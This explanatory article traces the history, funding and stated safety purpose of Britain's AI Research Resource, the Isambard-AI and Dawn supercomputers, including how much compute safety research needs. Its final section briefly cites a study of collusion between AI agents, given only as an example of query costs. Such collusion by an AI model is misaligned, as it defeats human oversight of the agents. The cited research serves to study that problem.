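# The UK AI Research Resource: the Isambard-AI and Dawn supercomputers and their safety-research purpose

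## Public computing for AI in Britain before the Bletchley summit

The AI Research Resource (AIRR) is a group of supercomputers that the British government funds and makes available for artificial intelligence research. Its first two machines are Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, and Dawn, at the University of Cambridge. Ministers announced the AIRR in March 2023 to support science and economic growth. That November, at an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, they tripled its budget to £300 million and said that it would also help researchers make advanced AI safe. The OECD's *AI Research Resource (AIRR)* (2026), an entry in a catalogue of national AI policies, lists academic researchers, industry and small firms among the resource's users.

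The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), a ministry formed in February 2023, created the AI Research Resource (AIRR). UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that funds research, manages access to it. The government set up the Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023 to study the risks of frontier AI, the official British term for the most capable general-purpose models. That November the Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute (AISI), whose staff test what advanced models can do and whether they could cause serious harm. It became the AI Security Institute in 2025.

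### Compute, GPUs and the cloud

These machines supply what people in the field call "compute", which is processing power together with the memory, storage and networking that large calculations need. The UK government's *Independent Review of The Future of Compute* (2023), produced by an outside panel led by the AI researcher Zoubin Ghahramani, uses the word only for systems that combine all four "at scale to tackle computational tasks beyond the capabilities of everyday computers". This definition covers weather forecasting as well as chatbots. The government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) describes compute more narrowly, as "the processing power behind every AI breakthrough".

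Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting a very large set of numbers until the model does well on examples. Nearly all of the arithmetic is multiplying and adding big tables of numbers, and most of the multiplications do not depend on one another, so a suitable chip can do thousands of them at once. The central processing unit (CPU) of an ordinary computer handles many kinds of task but only a few at a time. A graphics processing unit (GPU), originally designed for drawing images, does many simple calculations in parallel. Ghahramani's panel said that GPUs and other specialised chips, or accelerators, were "orders of magnitude" faster and more energy-efficient for AI work. The panel used the A100 chip, from the American company Nvidia, as its yardstick.

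Training the largest models takes thousands of GPUs working on a single job for weeks or months. The GPUs constantly exchange intermediate results, so slow links between them leave expensive hardware idle. A supercomputer connects many processors with links fast enough to let them work as one machine.

A cloud computing company rents out its machines over the internet, and the hardware can be much the same as a supercomputer's. Customers pay and can usually start at once, whereas a researcher who wants time on a British public supercomputer typically submits a proposal, waits for reviewers to judge it, and then pays nothing. Computing for AI is measured in GPU hours, each of which is one GPU in use for one hour. A customer with enough money can rent the equivalent of a supercomputer. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, used 10,000 GPUs in Microsoft's cloud in 2020. University researchers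 told the panel that they could not afford to work at anything like that scale, and some users complained about the high charges for moving their data out of the cloud.

According to one of the panel's case studies, researchers from Imperial College London and the AI company DeepMind found a way in 2020 to use neural networks, the type of program behind modern AI, to approximate the equation that governs how molecules behave. The work took 850,000 GPU hours. No British public machine was big enough, the industrial partners could not open their own systems to the project, and the commercial cloud was too expensive and lacked suitable links between chips, so the team used JUWELS Booster, a public supercomputer in Germany.

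### Petaflops and precision

The usual measure of a supercomputer is how many floating-point operations, or flops, it performs per second. A floating-point operation is one addition or multiplication on numbers with a fractional part. A petaflop is a thousand million million of these per second, and an exaflop is a thousand petaflops.

The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many digits each number carries. Scientific simulation normally uses 64 bits per number, or about sixteen significant digits, because small rounding errors can build up over millions of steps. AI models can work with much lower precision, often 16 bits or fewer, and GPUs have special circuits that do such calculations many times faster. TOP500, the international ranking of supercomputers, uses a 64-bit test, on which the Italian machine Leonardo reached 175 petaflops in 2022. That was about nine times the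 20 petaflops of ARCHER2, then Britain's most powerful public computer. The panel also credited Leonardo with "10 exaflops of AI performance", which is 57 times its 64-bit result. Comparing that AI figure with ARCHER2's 64-bit result would make Leonardo appear 500 times faster.

"Exascale" refers to the stricter measure of at least one exaflop at the precision that scientific simulation requires. The American machine Frontier passed that mark in 2022. Writers also use "exaflops" for a total amount of calculation, which causes further confusion. When the panel said the largest training runs needed "millions of exaflops", it meant the total for the whole run. A machine running at one exaflop would take about twelve days to complete each million.

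### The shortage in 2022

Rishi Sunak, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, launched the review at London Tech Week in June 2022. The UK government (2022) asked it to assess the country's computing needs and propose "cost-effective solutions". Ghahramani was a professor at Cambridge and a vice president of research at Google. The other members came from the universities of Edinburgh and Oxford, the consultancy Accenture and the trade body techUK. They published their report on 6 March 2023.

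Their main finding on AI was that publicly supported researchers in Britain had fewer than 1,000 A100s between them. A footnote lists 456 in the Tursa machine, 320 at Cambridge and 208 in the Baskerville machine, or 984 in all. Even that total overstates what AI researchers could use. The chips were in three separate systems, so no one could use them all on a single job, and Tursa, with nearly half of them, belonged to DiRAC, a facility that mainly serves theoretical research. A fourth machine, JADE, had 504 GPUs of the previous generation. Firm plans would add 256 A100s in 2023 and another 90 by 2025.

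The existing machines were full or nearly full. Baskerville averaged 82% use in 2022, and anything above 80% is near the practical maximum for a shared system because queued jobs rarely fit the free space exactly. Cambridge had allocated all its time six months ahead, and DiRAC's managers reported 120% oversubscription. These figures come from the facilities' directors, who had an interest in expansion, and any service that is free to its users can be expected to have queues. But the figures fit the cases the panel collected from researchers. For example, a group at University College London and King's College London that was building AI models of brain scans had to buy small clusters and rely on free time on Cambridge-1, Nvidia's supercomputer.

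Two other statistics from the review were quoted more widely but are weaker measures of Britain's capacity for AI. One is that Britain had 1.3% of the world's compute capacity in November 2022. This figure appears to rest on the TOP500 list. Gilbert + Tobin, a law firm summarising an earlier study of research computing, gives 1.2% as the share of the eleven British machines then on that list. TOP500 ranks only computers whose owners submit results, and does so at 64-bit precision, so it is a poor guide to the private clusters on which companies train AI. The other statistic is that ARCHER2 ranked 28th in the world and was 56 times less powerful than Frontier. ARCHER2 would have been of little use for AI at any rank, because it runs on CPUs and, as Gilbert + Tobin note, lacks the accelerators that most AI methods require.

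The GPU counts are the better comparison. The table shows the panel's figures beside those from State of AI's *Compute Index*, a later count of large GPU clusters.

| Machine or owner | GPUs, according to the 2023 review | A100s, according to State of AI |
|---|---|---|
| British public machines together | 984 A100s | no total |
| Perlmutter (United States, public) | 6,000 A100s | 7,168 |
| Leonardo (Italy, partly EU-funded) | 14,000 A100s | 13,824 |
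| OpenAI, 2020 | 10,000, in Microsoft's cloud | no figure |
| Meta, 2022 | 21,400 A100s, some in Microsoft's cloud | 16,000, in its own cluster |

The differences between the columns are small compared with the gap between them and the British total. AI researchers had only part of Perlmutter and Leonardo, which also serve physicists, chemists and climate scientists, while the companies used their chips only for AI. The panel quoted an even larger number from Anthropic, the American AI company, which had suggested that public researchers in the United States would need about 100,000 top GPUs to compete with private laboratories.

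British scientists could apply for time on foreign machines, and one told the panel they had received six times more GPU hours on a European system than any British system could offer. But many of the European machines open to British users were due for retirement by 2027, and after Brexit Britain had no guaranteed access to their successors.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington, surveyed AI researchers and found that compute was not their main constraint. More named talent than compute as the limit on their choice of projects, and academics reported using about as much hardware as people in industry. Both groups did worry about having enough compute to contribute in future. The survey covered AI research at large, much of which needs only modest hardware, whereas the panel's complaint was about the largest projects, which cannot run without thousands of linked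 GPUs.

### Recommendation 6

The panel made ten recommendations, including a ten-year strategy, a national coordinating body and an exascale computer by 2026. The government's own science office had already told it, in a report on large-scale computing, that it needed a team in charge of the subject (UK government, 2021).

Recommendation 6 called on the government to establish "a UK AI Research Resource by summer 2023", with at least 3,000 top-specification accelerators, useful datasets and skilled support staff. Academic and commercial users would both have access. Any AI researcher in the country could get a small amount of computing time for exploratory work, under an arrangement modelled on a Canadian scheme, and larger projects would compete for time in frequent calls. The panel also wanted accelerators in every later public machine, from the exascale computer down to university clusters,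 so that AI researchers would not have to use systems designed for other sciences.

In its section on "The need for AI compute", the panel says it considered the existing supply to British academics, what competitor countries were buying, and the scale needed to support the research community while also allowing large training runs. It shows no calculation for the figure of 3,000, which is a judgement. The figure was about three times the stock of A100s at the time and roughly a fifth of the number in Leonardo.

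The panel offered two benchmarks. French researchers had trained BLOOM, a large language model, on 384 A100s over four months. A Chinese university group and a start-up had trained another, GLM-130B, on 768 A100s in a little over two months. Each run took about 1.1 million GPU hours. A machine with 3,000 A100s could in principle do the same job in just over two weeks, leaving most of the year for other users. Tursa, the largest British system in the count, would have needed more than three months, even with no other users. The proposed resource was therefore large enough to support serious academic work on language models in Britain. It would not have matched the resources of Meta or OpenAI, and the panel did not claim it would. The panel called 3,000 A100s enough for "the immediate term" and expected the number to rise with demand.

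The summer 2023 timetable was less plausible, because it left only a few months and the panel acknowledged that large systems take time to buy and build. Suppliers had told the panel to allow about 18 months from contract to operation for an exascale machine. As a stopgap, the panel suggested renting commercial cloud capacity, which could also serve as a trial and inform the business case for a permanent facility.

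Delay matters because the leading machines keep getting faster. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers has doubled every nine months. At that rate, it quadruples in the 18 months it might take to install a public one. The panel also described rapid growth in the compute behind the largest models, but its figures are inconsistent. It wrote that this compute had grown ten-billion-fold in ten years and, elsewhere, that it was doubling about every six months, which would amount to about a million-fold over ten years. Either figure is far greater than the growth in performance of the world's fastest computer, which rose by a factor of 626 from 2010.

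### The reasons the panel gave

Most of the argument for recommendation 6 concerned science, economic growth and retaining researchers. AI was already speeding up work on proteins, materials and medical images, and British scientists without accelerators would have to leave further advances to others. Successful research would spread through the economy via start-ups and university spin-outs. The panel cited an estimate that AI-assisted research could double productivity growth from its average over the previous 75 years. It also feared that good researchers would leave the universities, or the country, for places with better machines, though it admitted that its evidence was anecdotal.

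The panel also argued for compute on grounds of national influence, writing that without enough of it Britain "lacks the agency to steer the development of frontier AI" in line with its own values and objectives. It wrote approvingly of a plan by the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, to build a "sovereign" British language model, at a time when only a handful of mostly foreign companies could train such systems. Self-reliance was therefore part of the case from the beginning, and later governments would put it near the centre of their computing plans.

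Safety received much less attention, appearing twice in the discussion of AI research. In the chapter on users, the panel observed that academics who depend on companies for computing time lose some independence, and added that this "has implications for oversight and safety", but did not elaborate. In the chapter on infrastructure, a single paragraph acknowledges that compute-intensive AI poses "novel risks" and that much of the research is dual-use, meaning that people could use it for harmful as well as useful ends. There the panel suggested that the government might consider ethics and safety oversight of such work, and that public investment in compute could support research into technical ways of monitoring who uses large amounts of computing power to train advanced systems.

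That last suggestion is the closest the review comes to proposing safety research as a use for the new machines. Otherwise it treats safety as supervision of the people who use them. It never proposes that researchers use public GPUs to test advanced models for dangerous behaviour, and recommendation 6 does not mention safety. In *Response to the UK’s Future of Compute Review*, Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues (2023) welcomed the AIRR but objected that the risks got "only a short paragraph in a long report", even though several of the group had stressed them in evidence to the panel the year before.

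### The March 2023 Budget

The Chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, responded for the government within days. On 15 March he told the House of Commons that "AI needs computing horsepower" and committed around £900 million to carrying out the review's recommendations "for an Exascale supercomputer". His *Spring Budget 2023 speech* (Hunt, 2023) did not mention the AI Research Resource. The next day, in an announcement headed *Government commits up to £3.5 billion to future of tech and science* (UK government, 2023), DSIT said the same £900 million would pay for the exascale machine "and a dedicated AI Research Resource". DSIT listed the benefits as a better understanding of climate change, new drugs and the potential of AI.

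A week later the science minister, George Freeman (2023), added in *ICT*, a written parliamentary answer, that the spending was "subject to business case approval" and that the first investments would start that year. In February, the Stanford HAI article *New Report Details Costs and Structure of a National AI Research Resource* (2023) had reported on an American plan for a similar resource, at $2.6 billion over six years.

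Researchers who ran large scientific computations were unsure what the Budget had promised them. In *The UK's lack of long-term vision on supercomputing does not compute*, Peter Coveney and fellow academics pointed out that its wording could mean either that the government wanted a separate AI machine or simply that an exascale computer full of GPUs would suit AI better than anything Britain already had. They had reason to be wary, because in 2010 the research council in charge of supercomputing had announced that there would be no national machine after 2012.

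Hunt, DSIT and Freeman did not say how the £900 million would be divided. The £100 million figure for the AIRR comes from statements that autumn. UKRI's *£300 million to launch first phase of new AI Research Resource* (2023), published in November, traced a £100 million investment in the AIRR to the Spring Budget, and the UK government also said it had announced £100 million in March. In September, however, ministers were still citing the full £900 million as the backing for their AIRR plans. If the November account is right, the AIRR's share was one ninth of the package, and the other £800 million or so was for the exascale machine, which a later government cancelled and then revived.

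The Budget also promised a taskforce, which Research Live's *UK budget provides AI investment and R&D support* describes as a body to advance "UK sovereign capability in foundation models", the large general-purpose models behind systems such as ChatGPT. In April, according to the University of Cambridge's *Cambridge AI expert delivers Future of Compute Review to the UK government*, Sunak, by then Prime Minister, gave the taskforce a separate £100 million and now described its work as helping Britain build and adopt "the next generation of safe AI". The taskforce later became the Frontier AI Taskforce.

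## The November 2023 announcement and what it promised

On 13 September 2023, DSIT named Bristol as the site of the AI Research Resource. On 1 November, the first day of the Bletchley Park summit, the Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, tripled the resource's budget, added a second machine in Cambridge and made the safety of advanced AI its main stated purpose, which it had not been in September.

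### From innovation to safety

The UK government's September press release, *Bristol set to host UK’s most powerful supercomputer to turbocharge AI innovation*, is almost entirely about innovation. DSIT described a national resource for "researchers and industry experts spearheading AI innovation and scientific discovery", with enough GPUs to train large language models. Safety gets a brief mention, in a phrase about work on "the potential and safe use of the technology". Donelan mentioned the Frontier AI Taskforce once, at the end of a sentence on AI's "game-changing potential". A closing paragraph promotes the coming summit without connecting it to the computer.

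In November DSIT reversed the order and put safety first. The UK government's *Technology Secretary announces investment boost* opens with the Taskforce and "leading British researchers" using the machines "to analyse the safety of advanced AI models". The Taskforce would now have priority access, and DSIT named some of the dangers it would work on, including bioweapons and cyberattacks. Donelan had spoken in September of "backing the future of British innovation", but she now wanted to secure Britain's place as "a world-leader in AI safety".

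The September release twice names industry experts as users, whereas the November announcement mentions companies only as suppliers of equipment. This was a change of presentation, since UKRI said on the day of the November announcement that the AIRR would serve "public researchers, academia, and industry". In September, the name AIRR referred only to Isambard-AI, but by November it also covered Dawn.

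DSIT's November announcement kept the scientific uses and made them more specific. The September release had referred only to scientific discovery in general, although the IET, an engineering institution, had already listed drug discovery and climate research in its report at the time, *One of Europe's fastest supercomputers to be built in Bristol*. In November DSIT named drug discovery and clean energy in the same sentence as testing safety features. It listed fusion energy, healthcare and climate modelling as Dawn's targets, but not safety.

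Officials' working documents describe a safety purpose for Isambard-AI, which suggests that they did not add it for the summit. Two days before the summit, Ian Hogarth, the Taskforce's chair, reported in DSIT's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023) that his team had helped DSIT and the university to set up Isambard-AI. He wanted it for "more compute intensive safety research", such as large experiments in interpretability, the study of how a model works internally. The University of Bristol's *Isambard AI* (2023), a contract notice that few people outside the computer industry would have read, states that the machine would support several initiatives, "particularly on AI safety and foundational models". The university's *Isambard AI Project Description*, which sets out the terms of the government grant, also includes research on "frontier risk mitigation, particularly AI safety".

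Safety research was therefore one of several purposes of the Bristol machine. The project description lists the Taskforce as an intended user alongside universities, non-profit research organisations and other public bodies, and gives it no priority over them. Even DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the new body's founding paper, first mentions Isambard-AI as an example of the opportunities of AI, next to hospital trials of breast cancer detection, and discusses it as a tool for safety research only near the end.

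### The promises

The government's statements of 1 and 2 November contain seven promises that a later observer could try to check.

| Subject | What the government promised |
|---|---|
| Budget | £300 million in place of £100 million |
| Isambard-AI | Running from summer 2024, with 5,000 Nvidia chips and over 200 petaflops |
| Dawn | Running within two months, with over 1,000 Intel chips |
| Connection | Researchers able to use both machines at the same time |
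| Capacity | More than 30 times that of existing public AI computing |
| Priority access | For the Taskforce, and from 2 November for AISI |
| Support for AISI | Computing for its research on the safety of frontier models |

The last two are much vaguer than the rest. DSIT did not say whether priority meant a reserved share of the machines, a shorter wait or the right to interrupt other people's jobs, and gave no number of GPU hours. The intended beneficiary also changed. On 1 November DSIT promised priority to the Taskforce and said only that the AIRR would "support" AISI. The next day the Taskforce became AISI, and the UK government announced in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* that the new institute had priority access. DSIT repeated this in the founding paper, which Donelan presented to Parliament.

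The public date for Isambard-AI was firmer than the one in the grant terms. The project description calls summer 2024 a "shared ambition" and warns that factors outside the university's control might slow the installation. A test system with 168 accelerators was due by 31 March 2024 and the full machine by 30 September, with research on it starting in December after final acceptance. A scientist who read the press release might have expected to start work up to half a year earlier.

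DSIT said Dawn would be running in two months, but Dawn's director, Paul Calleja, described the first phase as "deployed and ready to use now" in the University of Cambridge's *Cambridge, Intel and Dell join forces on UK’s fastest AI supercomputer*. Both statements could be true if the hardware was in place but still needed testing. Neither Dawn nor Isambard-AI was fully operational in July 2024, as the minister Kanishka Narayan later told Parliament in an answer on Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

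The promised connection between the two machines was limited to shared access. UKRI said that a "cloud-based service layer" called Scientific OpenStack, developed with Cambridge and the small Bristol company StackHPC, would let researchers reach both systems concurrently. This layer does not join the chips in Bristol and Cambridge into one large computer, so researchers could not sensibly spread a single training run across the two. The sites also use different makers' chips, so researchers may have to adapt their programs to move from one to the other.

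### Where the £300 million came from and went

The government had settled on a larger budget before the summit. The University of Bristol invited bids for Isambard-AI on 13 September, the day of the first press release, and allowed two weeks for replies. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) submitted the only bid. The university had finished its evaluation by 2 October and notified the other suppliers on 18 October. The contract came to £175.9 million before VAT, which a £100 million programme could not have covered, so officials must have been planning for more by mid-October. The project description also refers to a funding agreement of 23 October between UKRI and its sponsor department. The waiting period before the university could sign with HPE ended on 31 October, and Donelan announced the money the next morning.

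DSIT assigned £225 million of the £300 million to Isambard-AI. The HPE contract would cost about £211 million if the university had to pay 20% VAT, leaving £14 million for everything else. If the university could reclaim the tax, £49 million would remain. Under its terms, the grant also had to cover site preparation and five years of electricity, security and staff, although the HPE contract included five years of technical support.

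Two accounts of the other £75 million conflict. ITPro's *UK supercomputer boom as HPE and Dell receive funding*, published that November, reports that it was going to Dell for Dawn. TechFinitive's *UK unveils its AI supercomputer*, which covers the Bristol machine's launch in July 2025, reports that Isambard-AI cost £225 million to build and would cost £75 million to run over five years, so the entire £300 million would be spent in Bristol.

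The £75 million in ITPro's account probably did not pay only for the machine already standing in Cambridge. Dawn has 1,024 GPUs, so the price would be more than £60,000 for each, even after subtracting VAT. The HPE contract works out at about £32,000 for each of Isambard-AI's 5,448 chips, including storage, networking and support, and Dell is unlikely to have charged twice as much per chip. ITPro also reported that a second phase of Dawn, ten times as powerful, was due in 2024, and the £75 million would be easier to explain if it included that phase. DSIT's announcement gives no figure for Dawn.

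Ministers were also unclear about whether the additional £200 million was new. In October Viscount Camrose told the House of Lords, in an answer on Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), that the £900 million commitment from the March Budget had "led to investment" in Isambard-AI. The following March an MP asked how much of the £900 million the government had allocated. The science minister, Andrew Griffith, cited the £300 million for the AIRR in reply, which implies that it came out of the package. Yet in another answer on Parallel Parliament, apparently from the same year, DSIT described the Budget package and then said the government had "also confirmed additional investment" for the AIRR.

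The first £100 million probably came from the £900 million March package, while the extra £200 million from the summit was probably new money. Times Higher Education's *Autumn statement* reported that in the Autumn Statement of 22 November 2023, Hunt added a further £500 million for compute and put total planned investment at "more than £1.5 billion". The March package and the £500 million make only £1.4 billion, but including the £200 million brings the total to £1.6 billion, which fits Hunt's figure. This is not proof, because the Treasury may have counted some other computing project. UKRI's *AI Research Resource funding opportunity launches* (2024) makes clear that the £500 million was on top of the £300 million first phase.

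Later totals differ because they cover different things. In June 2025, the UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025) still called Isambard-AI and Dawn the "first £300 million phase". Less than three weeks later, DSIT's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* (2025) put investment in the same two machines at about £350 million by 2030. The Bristol grant expires at roughly that time, so the extra £50 million may be operating costs or spending on Dawn that the 2023 figure left out. TechFinitive's figures of £300 million for Bristol and £50 million for Cambridge also add up to £350 million, but DSIT published no breakdown with its figure.

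*A decisive shift to power British AI*, a much later UK government plan, sets aside £250 million for specialised chips in a machine that will join the AIRR after Isambard-AI and Dawn. That figure is also cited as a total, but it is not part of the 2023 budget.

### The thirty-fold claim

The official releases gave different baselines for the promised 30-fold increase in computing capacity. In the body of its release, DSIT promised a more than 30-fold improvement on "the UK's current largest public AI computing tools", which most naturally means the biggest existing facility, though the plural leaves some doubt. UKRI promised "at least a thirty-fold increase to the UK's AI supercomputing capacity", a comparison with all the AI supercomputing capacity the country had. The Prime Minister's release of 2 November used the same baseline as UKRI. The summary at the top of DSIT's release omitted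 "AI" and said that "British supercomputing" as a whole would grow 30-fold.

DSIT and UKRI did not show their calculations, but the Ghahramani review's figures are enough to attempt one. The review counted 984 public A100s, including 456 in Tursa. Isambard-AI's 5,448 chips are far fewer than 30 times either number, so the 30-fold claim depends on how much faster each new chip is. ITPro reported 21 AI exaflops for Isambard-AI. Leonardo gets 10 AI exaflops from about 14,000 A100s, and at that rate Britain's 984 would provide about 0.7.

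The two figures are not directly comparable, because Isambard-AI's 21 exaflops are for 8-bit arithmetic and Leonardo's 10 are for 16-bit. Nvidia's newer chips run half as fast at 16 bits as at 8, so Isambard-AI's 16-bit figure would be about 10.5 exaflops.

| Isambard-AI compared with | By number of chips | By advertised AI exaflops | With both at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 984 public A100s | 5.5 times | 30 times | 15 times |
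| Tursa alone | 12 times | 64 times | 32 times |

Dawn would raise all of these somewhat, since it adds about a fifth to the number of chips. DSIT's comparison with the largest existing facility is therefore sound. UKRI's comparison with the national total reaches a factor of 30 only because it compares 8-bit performance with 16-bit, and a factor of about 15 would have been fairer. Some users can use the lower precision and would see more of the advertised gain, but a researcher who moved an existing 16-bit program to Bristol unchanged would not.

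The version of the claim without "AI" is wrong on any reading. DSIT itself said that Isambard-AI would reach 200 petaflops on general scientific work, ten times faster than the UK's fastest machine. Duckett put Dawn at about 20 petaflops in *New supercomputers will put the UK 'first in the queue'*, a report for chemical engineers. Together, the two machines would have had 11 times the power of ARCHER2, and a smaller multiple of the UK's total supercomputing power.

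### How people received it

The general press reported the safety purpose. Reuters' *Britain to invest 300 million pounds in AI supercomputing* (2023) opens by describing two supercomputers that would "support research into making advanced artificial intelligence models safe", which is close to DSIT's wording.

Specialist publications focused more on the hardware and how their own readers might use it. Duckett opened with the "boon" for industrial researchers, and put fusion power and drugs ahead of testing AI models. Computer Weekly's *UK government pledges £225m to fund University of Bristol AI supercomputer build* called Isambard-AI "much-hyped" and listed its fields as robotics, big data, climate change and drug discovery. ITPro covered the news mainly as business won by HPE and Dell, and presented the spending and the summit together as an attempt to make Britain an international research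 hub.

The people building the machines emphasised different things. In the University of Bristol's *Unprecedented £225m investment to create UK's most powerful supercomputer in Bristol* (2023), the project's leader, Simon McIntosh-Smith, talked about capacity for researchers and industry and did not mention safety. The university covered safety in a later paragraph taken almost word for word from DSIT. In the same announcement, Ian Buck of Nvidia said the project showed "the importance for nations to create their own infrastructure", a view in which Nvidia has a commercial interest because it sells chips to nations. Calleja, interviewed for DCD's *Breaking Dawn*, saw the investment as overdue because Britain had been "radically underfunding" the field for 10 to 15 years.

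Few commentators asked whether the computers would do for safety what DSIT said they would. The four specialists whom Duckett quoted on the summit discussed public engagement, disinformation, professional licensing and training, but not the computers. Julian David of techUK came closest when he welcomed AISI in the government's own press release and called it "vital" for the institute to get enough computing power and skilled people. In the same release, Dom Hallas of the Startup Coalition hoped for future initiatives on compute, perhaps because he doubted that start-ups would get much from the £300 million announcement the day before.

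According to Datek's *AI and quantum research at centre of UK science and tech announcements*, critics had called the original £900 million modest by international standards, and Hunt's extra £500 million followed that criticism. The extra money came three weeks after the Bletchley summit. DSIT's *Science, Innovation and Technology backed in Chancellor's 2023 Autumn Statement* (2023) justified this expansion of the AIRR by citing new drugs, a better understanding of climate change, higher productivity and the needs of start-ups. It did not mention AI safety as a reason for buying more computers.

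## The argument that safety research needs public computers

DSIT promised at Bletchley that the AIRR would help researchers analyse the safety of advanced models. The argument for using public computers this way dates back to evidence that AI governance researchers sent to the Ghahramani panel in 2022. On this view, safety research needs a great deal of compute, a few companies hold most of it, and researchers who depend on those companies cannot scrutinise them freely, so the state should supply the compute instead.

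Even if all of that is true, the government has alternatives to building a supercomputer. It could give researchers money to rent chips, or press the companies to open their models to outsiders. Some of the people who first made the argument also raised these alternatives.

### The evidence of 2022

In *Future of compute review*, Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues (2022) recommended giving universities more compute, including for safety and security research. Two of the five worked for Anthropic, and the others came from the University of Cambridge and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. The group reasoned that whoever has large-scale compute determines which interests shape AI, and that more compute in universities would make commercial research easier to scrutinise. They also asked the government to monitor how AI developers use compute, which is easier to count than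 data or talent and comes from only a few suppliers.

Heim and Anderljung (2022) made the case in *Future of Compute Review*, a separate submission with almost the same title. They wrote on behalf of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research organisation in Oxford, and cited a finding that private laboratories had built every AI system that had set a new record for training compute since 2016. Their main worry was that fewer outside experts would be able to examine the largest models. Just running BLOOM, a language model trained in France, took more than 350 gigabytes of memory, and a server that could hold it cost over $199,000.

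Heim and Anderljung were less sure that the state should buy a machine. They asked the panel to consider whether researchers would do better with money, which they could spend on staff, data or compute. They suggested two reasons to favour a machine, which were that university purchasing rules might hinder researchers and that a national buyer could negotiate lower prices. They also wanted any public compute fund to host models, possibly including some from private companies, behind an application programming interface (API), which lets outsiders query a model without having a copy of it.

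### The joint response of 2023

When the panel's report appeared in March 2023 with a single paragraph on risks, Whittlestone, Avin, Heim and Anderljung answered it together with Girish Sastry of OpenAI. Whittlestone and colleagues made four requests in this response:

- Users who want large amounts of time on the AIRR should have to show that they will use it responsibly, or accept outside review.
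- AI companies should report training runs above a very high threshold, at first perhaps in a voluntary pilot, and might later need a licence for them.
- Firms that sell very large amounts of compute should check who their customers are, as banks do.
- The AIRR should offer researchers API access to frontier models as well as computing time.

The request for API access weakens the argument for public chips. Whittlestone and colleagues valued a national machine partly because academics could use it to scrutinise the world's leading models, but they pointed out that access to companies' existing models might achieve this "more directly". DSIT's promises about the AIRR that November did not include access to companies' models or outside review for the largest users.

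It is unclear how far the response represented the views of the organisations involved. CSER, the Cambridge centre where Avin worked, announced it as a joint response by four bodies, including OpenAI. But GovAI's page for the response by Whittlestone and colleagues attributes the views to the individual signatories and not to GovAI. It is safer to conclude only that one OpenAI employee agreed with it. Even so, people from two leading AI companies helped argue for more outside scrutiny of such companies.

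### Dependence on the companies

In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues found that as the compute gap between universities and industry widened, purely academic teams became rarer in compute-intensive research, especially on foundation models. They expected universities to contribute less critical evaluation of these models as a result. Heim was a co-author, so the paper is not fully independent of GovAI's evidence. The compute gap also may not have caused the decline in academic teams, since companies attract researchers with salaries as well as chips.

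The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of data and AI, has looked at public compute in several countries. Its report *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 20 policymakers and experts, including the head of the Isambard-AI project and a DSIT official, who had a stake in the subject. Davies and Vipra list safety among the kinds of research that might be neglected without public compute, because it does not always match commercial priorities. They add that scarce compute in universities drives ambitious researchers into companies, which leaves fewer people to do third-party assessments.

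The Frontier AI Taskforce gave the government's version of the argument in its first progress report. It said that a neutral third party had to develop the tests for dangerous capabilities, because otherwise AI companies would be "marking their own homework".

In May 2026 CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, published a test of V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. DeepSeek's own results had put the model level with American models about two months old. CAISI (2026) chose its benchmarks in advance, included some that were not public, and found the model level with one about eight months old. CAISI is hardly neutral, since it belongs to a rival government, but it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model correctly. It ran the model on cloud GPUs, so the independent test required chips that DeepSeek did not control, but they did not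 have to be in a public supercomputer.

Public compute also removes only one kind of dependence on AI companies. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) says AISI made the work possible by providing time on Isambard-AI, but the project also used credits from OpenAI and Anthropic to generate training text and judge its models' answers. AISI has company backers for its Alignment Project, a programme of research on making AI models behave as intended, as the UK government announced in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Neither AISI nor the researchers it helps are fully separate from the industry they study, though this support does not prove that the companies influence the findings.

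### How much compute safety research uses

Only some kinds of safety research need large amounts of compute. Much depends on whether researchers have access to a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models private, while the developers of open-weight models publish theirs. The table gives figures from studies of the past two years. These figures cover different chips, from gaming cards to Nvidia's H200, and are accurate only to an order of magnitude.

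| Kind of research | What it needs besides compute | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| Querying a company's model remotely | The company's permission | None of the researcher's own |
| Running an open-weight model | Weights | 100 to 1,500 per study |
| Studying a model's internal workings | Weights | 25 to 600 per study |
| Fine-tuning | Weights, or the company's permission | 6 to 24 per run, 100 to 4,000 per study |
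| Training from scratch to compare data | Training data | 20,000 per small language model |

Researchers who query a company's model over the internet use the company's chips and pay by the amount of text. For *Who Else Is In?* (2026), a study of collusion between AI agents, queries to models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic cost a few hundred dollars in all. A broad set of standard tests can cost more. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) gives $2,437 as the price of running one such set on Kimi K3, a large Chinese model. Outsiders cannot measure how much computing the companies' chips do for these queries, so *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), which tests how safely chatbots handle psychiatric cases, leaves that hardware out of its compute figures.

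A researcher who runs an open-weight model has to supply the chips, and the model's memory needs set the minimum number. The memory needed is roughly the number of parameters (the model's individual weights) multiplied by the bytes each one takes up. BLOOM has 176 billion parameters at two bytes each, which gives the 350 gigabytes that Heim and Anderljung mentioned. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, according to *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026). Even at one byte each, the weights alone would need twelve H200s, which have 141 gigabytes apiece. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would need twenty.

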